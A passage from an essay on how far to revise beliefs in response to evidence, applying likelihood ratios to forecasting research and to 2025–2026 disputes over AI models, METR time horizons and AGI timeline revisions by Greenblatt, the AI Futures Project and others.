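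Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, then to 70% again, when the evidence by then warrants 80%. They have moved too much along the way and still ended up too close to 50%. Overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news would produce this pattern, although the tournament data aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

The tournament's organizers also randomly assigned about half of the participants to roughly an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. The training improved accuracy by 8% to 10%, and trained forecasters made updates 12% smaller than untrained ones. Because the assignment was random, the training probably caused both effects.

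The researchers estimated that the smaller updates accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy. This figure is less secure because they didn't randomly assign people to make smaller updates. Training in base rates could have improved people's first forecasts, making them more accurate and leaving less to revise. Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling forecasters to make small updates.

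### Advice about how far to move

In *Update more slowly!*, David Manheim recommends thinking before changing a belief and, if no decision depends on the answer, saving the evidence for later. One reader described the mistake of comparing familiar explanations without noticing that none of them fits the evidence well. Adding "something else" to the list of explanations helps, but Manheim points out that it can come to explain everything. In the card experiment, more reflective participants made smaller errors in both directions, which gives Manheim some support. But this is a correlation and doesn't show that five minutes' thought would help everyone.

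Scott Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* advises against large updates on shocks that a good forecast already allowed for. Alexander argues that before September 11, 2001, people could have used the record of smaller terrorist attacks to estimate how often an enormous one would happen, perhaps once in 50 years, and then kept that estimate after the attacks.

Alexander also describes how people in the effective altruism movement drew opposite lessons from two scandals. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, they concluded that companies need strong boards and that people should speak up early about a deceptive chief executive. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman, they concluded that strong boards are dangerous and that people should wait for proof. Swinging between these lessons is the kind of excess movement that the tournament researchers found in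 people who made large updates.

In Alexander's lab-leak example, proof of a leak should raise the forecast for the next decade only a little, but raise the credence that such leaks are common from 50% to over 75%. Whether someone has over-updated can therefore depend on which of their beliefs a critic looks at.

Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that large updates can be justified. Before Xu gives his name, a stranger might put the odds that it is "Mark Xu" at one to a million. Afterwards, they would probably bet at 20 to 1 that it is the name on his driver's license. That implies a likelihood ratio of 20 million from hearing two words, so even an update this large is not over-updating.

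Readers replied that such evidence rarely keeps adding up. Hearing Xu give the same name to a second person might be worth a ratio of 10 at most, because almost anything that would explain a false answer the first time would explain it again. It is therefore easy to go from one in a million to quite likely, and much harder to go from quite likely to nearly certain. (One reader thought even 20 to 1 was too generous, since the license might include a middle name.)

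How strong a piece of evidence is depends on the claim it is evidence for. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody, imagines asking someone whether they are evil. An evil person would also say no, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of less than 2. A commenter pointed out that the same "no" is fairly strong evidence that the person speaks English.

The advice is compatible if we apply it to different situations. Manheim, Alexander and Xu all consider how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. Few people would say their name was Mark Xu if it weren't. A trick coin would produce three heads without psychic powers, and we could expect an enormous terrorist attack eventually even if the threat had not grown. In *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, Xu adds that anyone confused enough to do the calculation explicitly probably doesn't have very strong evidence. This would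 explain why large updates are common in daily life and rarer in arguments between forecasters.

Judging the strength of evidence is still the hard part, and a general rule to update more or update less can't replace that judgment. In one experiment that Benjamin reviewed, the researchers gave people the correct answer after each of 60 problems. Their under-updating disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. When the researchers then gave them a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get about right, they over-updated.

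## Disputes over new AI models and timelines

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and many observers decided that China had caught up with the American AI companies. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, and many decided that AI progress was stalling. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) that both reactions went much too far and came from similar mistakes.

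### r1 and GPT-5

The mistake about cost matters most. Observers believed that r1 had cost only six million dollars, which made a good but ordinary model look astonishing. Mowshowitz calls that belief a false impression. With GPT-5, they assumed that OpenAI had used far more computing power than it had. A small gain from a huge increase in computing power would be evidence that adding more now brings less improvement, but a small gain from a model designed to be cheap to run is about as likely whether or not that is true. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company could have built a giant model but chose to keep running costs down.

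That choice may be evidence too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought GPT-5 probably didn't have a much better base model from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He took this as a sign that OpenAI saw weak returns from improving that stage.

The name also misled people. They had waited two years for a "GPT-5" that would match the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while OpenAI released its intermediate advances under names like o1 and o3. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes thought o3 should have been called GPT-5. If it had been, the same models would have disappointed people at a different time, or not at all.

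DeepSeek launched r1 with a clean app that displayed the model's reasoning. OpenAI's launch had usage limits and a faulty system for assigning questions to models, and users who missed an older model complained. A bad launch is about equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, so its likelihood ratio for stalled progress is close to 1.

People also compared different models. Many judged GPT-5 by its fast version and ignored the stronger GPT-5-Thinking. The improvement was large compared with the original GPT-4 but modest compared with o3, which was only a few months older. Mowshowitz agrees that it was no great leap over o3. The right comparison depends on what a person has already taken into account. Someone who raised their forecast after o3 should count only the improvement since then, because citing the whole gain since GPT-4 would count o3's gains twice.

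A broader measure supports Mowshowitz on GPT-5. Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) cites an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. On that index, GPT-5 fell in the middle of the recent trend, which was faster than the trend before 2024. People who expected the trend to continue therefore had little reason to change their forecasts, while those who expected a leap had reason to lower theirs, though not to rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

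Mowshowitz worried most about officials in Washington, who seemed to be deciding that AGI was no longer a concern. But he says the administration had settled on its policy months earlier and GPT-5 was only its latest talking point. If so, those officials hadn't over-updated, because GPT-5 hadn't changed their minds. He gives no before-and-after credences for anyone, so he can identify bad reasons for an update but can't measure its size.

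### Greenblatt's three forecasts

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his numerical estimate of the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He raised it again the following spring.

| Date of forecast | Credence | Odds | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 25% | 1 to 3 | |
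| August 2025 | about 15% | 3 to 17 | 0.53 |
| April 2026 | just under 30% | about 3 to 7 | about 2.4 |

The first change implies that the evidence of 2025 was about half as probable in a world where automation arrives by the end of 2028 as in one where it doesn't. Much of that evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Horizons had instead been doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the long-run average of 210 days but too slow for his fastest scenarios.

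Greenblatt reasonably lowered his forecast after faster-than-usual progress, but the same news should have raised the forecast of someone who expected the old rate to continue. He also counted 2025 as evidence against an early plateau, so his credence in automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.82.

The reader who asked whether Greenblatt was over-updating on one release suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, or to avoid alarming the public. Either motive would make an unimpressive GPT-5 likely no matter how close automation was. This weakens GPT-5 as evidence but does not affect the evidence from METR's doubling times. Greenblatt was relying mostly on evidence from the rest of the year, and he conceded in the comments at Redwood Research that a title about 2025 would have been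 more accurate.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt explained the rise. Two coding models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, had beaten his expectations. He didn't think this meant much by itself, because some models will always perform above the trend. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. Successive models from one company share much of their design, so a second surprise can largely repeat the first. Greenblatt reduced the risk of counting the same evidence twice by judging Opus 4.6 against what he expected after seeing Opus 4.5.

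He had also seen AIs complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. But the models' judgment was still poor and improving more slowly.

The size of the rise depends on how the milestone is defined. A footnote gives 30% for a weaker milestone, the point at which a company would do better to fire its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, the figure is "perhaps 26%". Using that figure lowers the second likelihood ratio from 2.4 to about 2 and returns Greenblatt's estimate almost exactly to where it started.

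With the rounded figures, his belief movement is 0.10² + 0.15², or about 0.03, while his uncertainty rose by about 0.02 instead of falling. This looks like over-updating, but the movement test holds only on average. Any rise from 15% to 30% counts as excess movement, even if the evidence fully justifies it, and is offset in the average by cases in which the forecast drops toward zero. Two changes on one unanswered question therefore can't show that he over-updated. Stronger evidence comes from his own admission that his guesses were unstable and that a week of further thought had moved them noticeably, which suggests that some of the movement was noise.

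### What changed in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its forecasters have changed their dates often, for differing reasons. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Eli Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and later to 2035.

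| Revision | Change | New evidence | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's AGI median from 2031 to 2033 | AI tools had slowed programmers down | Corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | Lifland's AGI median from 2033 to 2035 | None listed | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's automated-coder median from late 2029 to mid 2028 | New AI models with long time horizons | New METR task set; lower requirement |
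| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier | Programmers' speed-ups; company revenue | New methods; explicit condition |

The group published its new model in December 2025. Wiblin explains that the earlier version left out how improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Adding this moved the forecast dates one to two years later, without any news about AI. Correcting the omission isn't over-updating, even if the original forecast was careless.

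The forecasters also influence one another. When Kokotajlo gave the end of 2029 as his median in August 2025, he had just talked with Greenblatt and broadly agreed with the GPT-5 post. Someone who treated their forecasts as independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

The April revision concerned the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median also moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both forecasters had previously assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5, because of new AI models, a faster trend on METR's revised tasks, and their reanalysis of old data.

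Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, by extending the trend and by lowering the requirement. This is legitimate if the model was more useful than its time horizon implied, but it is double-counting if he was reacting to the same abilities that METR had measured.

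In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. It also made its dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically possible. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, but the group hadn't said so clearly. Adding the condition can make a date earlier even if nobody's beliefs about AI have changed. A reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the forecast. One member of the group thought it hadn't, because their forecasting model is meant to account for a stronger AI arriving every few months.

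In early 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian* and others had compared the old forecast's most likely year with a date the new model produced from median settings. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so this comparison can show a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. Reporters had also taken a date on the group's website that used Lifland's settings and attributed it to Kokotajlo, and some implied that the group had been confident of 2027. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median had still moved two to three years later since *AI 2027* came out.

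### Sorting the news of 2026

During 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. In a January 2026 review, Wiblin attributed this shift to two disappointments. Skills that models learned in math and coding hadn't spread to messier work, and more than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think longer, which is expensive. By then Opus 4.5 was already changing programmers' minds. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) called the January review perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

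The July review sorts the year's news by what Wiblin had expected. Five developments made him think AGI would come sooner:

- Useful AI agents arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had predicted.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research.
- Anthropic's Mythos model put capabilities about three months ahead of schedule.
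- Letting models think longer turned out to be cheaper than he had believed.

METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months, as he had expected, so they didn't change his timeline. He considered an AI's disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture ambiguous evidence, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at math. Only the models' continuing trouble with messy real-world tasks made him think AGI would come later, but overall his timeline shortened by about a year.

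Wiblin says the right update depends on what each person had predicted, so his list can't suit everyone. The five developments on it also overlap. Useful coding agents would bring in revenue and speed up Anthropic's research, so someone who had already updated on the agents should have expected some of the other developments. In the item about thinking time, Wiblin mostly reverses his January conclusion, after a Redwood Research analysis found that AI's costs had stayed at around 3% of a human's for the same tasks.

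Wiblin also said he would make a "really big update" if AI-run businesses began to compete successfully with those run by people. The company Andon Labs had put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

### One model or the whole trend

Single time-horizon estimates have caused several of these disputes. In late 2025, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. A skeptic complained that people were updating too much on this figure, because other benchmarks implied a little over three hours. If time horizons double every four months, the two estimates are about two months of progress apart.

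Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said she had made the opposite error by underestimating AI capabilities. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she raised her prediction to over 100 hours. She traced the mistake to starting from a rule of thumb that time horizons double twice a year. Extrapolating the pace since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and extrapolating the pace of 2025 alone would have given 54.

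Cotra's new guess rested partly on a very uncertain measurement. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. But she also had other evidence, including a browser and a compiler written by AI agents.

If the length kept doubling about every 3.5 months, as it did in 2025, 12 hours in February would grow to about 100 by the end of the year. Starting from the bottom of the confidence interval would give only about 45, so how much she should revise depends heavily on the 12-hour estimate.

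In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially on a task set that now includes much longer tasks.

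The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the 2025 pace. This supports Greenblatt's practice of reacting little to one model and more to several.

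A reliable trend can still be weak evidence about automating research. Newsroom America reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, people who treat METR's trend as a forecast of real research are using too large a likelihood ratio, even if METR measures the trend accurately.

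### The November 2026 report on Anthropic

The largest recent revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model.

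The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave a 50% chance that such an AI would exist before 2029.

Going from 4% to even odds on the speed-up requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24. METR's estimate could be that strong, because METR had access to Anthropic's data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 4% also came from a model that its makers never fully trusted, so their own credence may have been higher and needed less evidence to reach even odds. Lifland and colleagues also had support from several simpler extrapolations, which pointed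 to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

One alternative explanation is that Mythos, a much larger model than its predecessors, caused a single jump. In July Wiblin had favored this explanation because progress seemed to return to its old pace afterwards, but he warned that two data points were too few to settle the question. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump being the whole explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. If that is what happened, someone who extrapolates the full doubling would be projecting a one-time gain into the future.

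In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward AI automating research soon, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Faster progress so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but it doesn't rule out a shortage later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the METR report had changed many people's views, but thought the acceleration had already been obvious. A small update may be right for Mowshowitz and a large one for people who hadn't expected the acceleration.

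Dismissing each new result as noise can lead to under-updating. Suppose three releases each favor early automation by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, someone who gave early automation a 15% chance should rise to 37%, but a person who ignores each result as weak will stay at 15%. If all three reflect the same advance in training, the correct figure is only about 21%. Waiting for a decisive measurement may not help, because by mid-2026 the best models were too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure well. Cotra wrote early that year that she no longer knew of a solid trend showing that full automation of AI research was far off. She still gave it about a 10% chance of happening by the end of that year.
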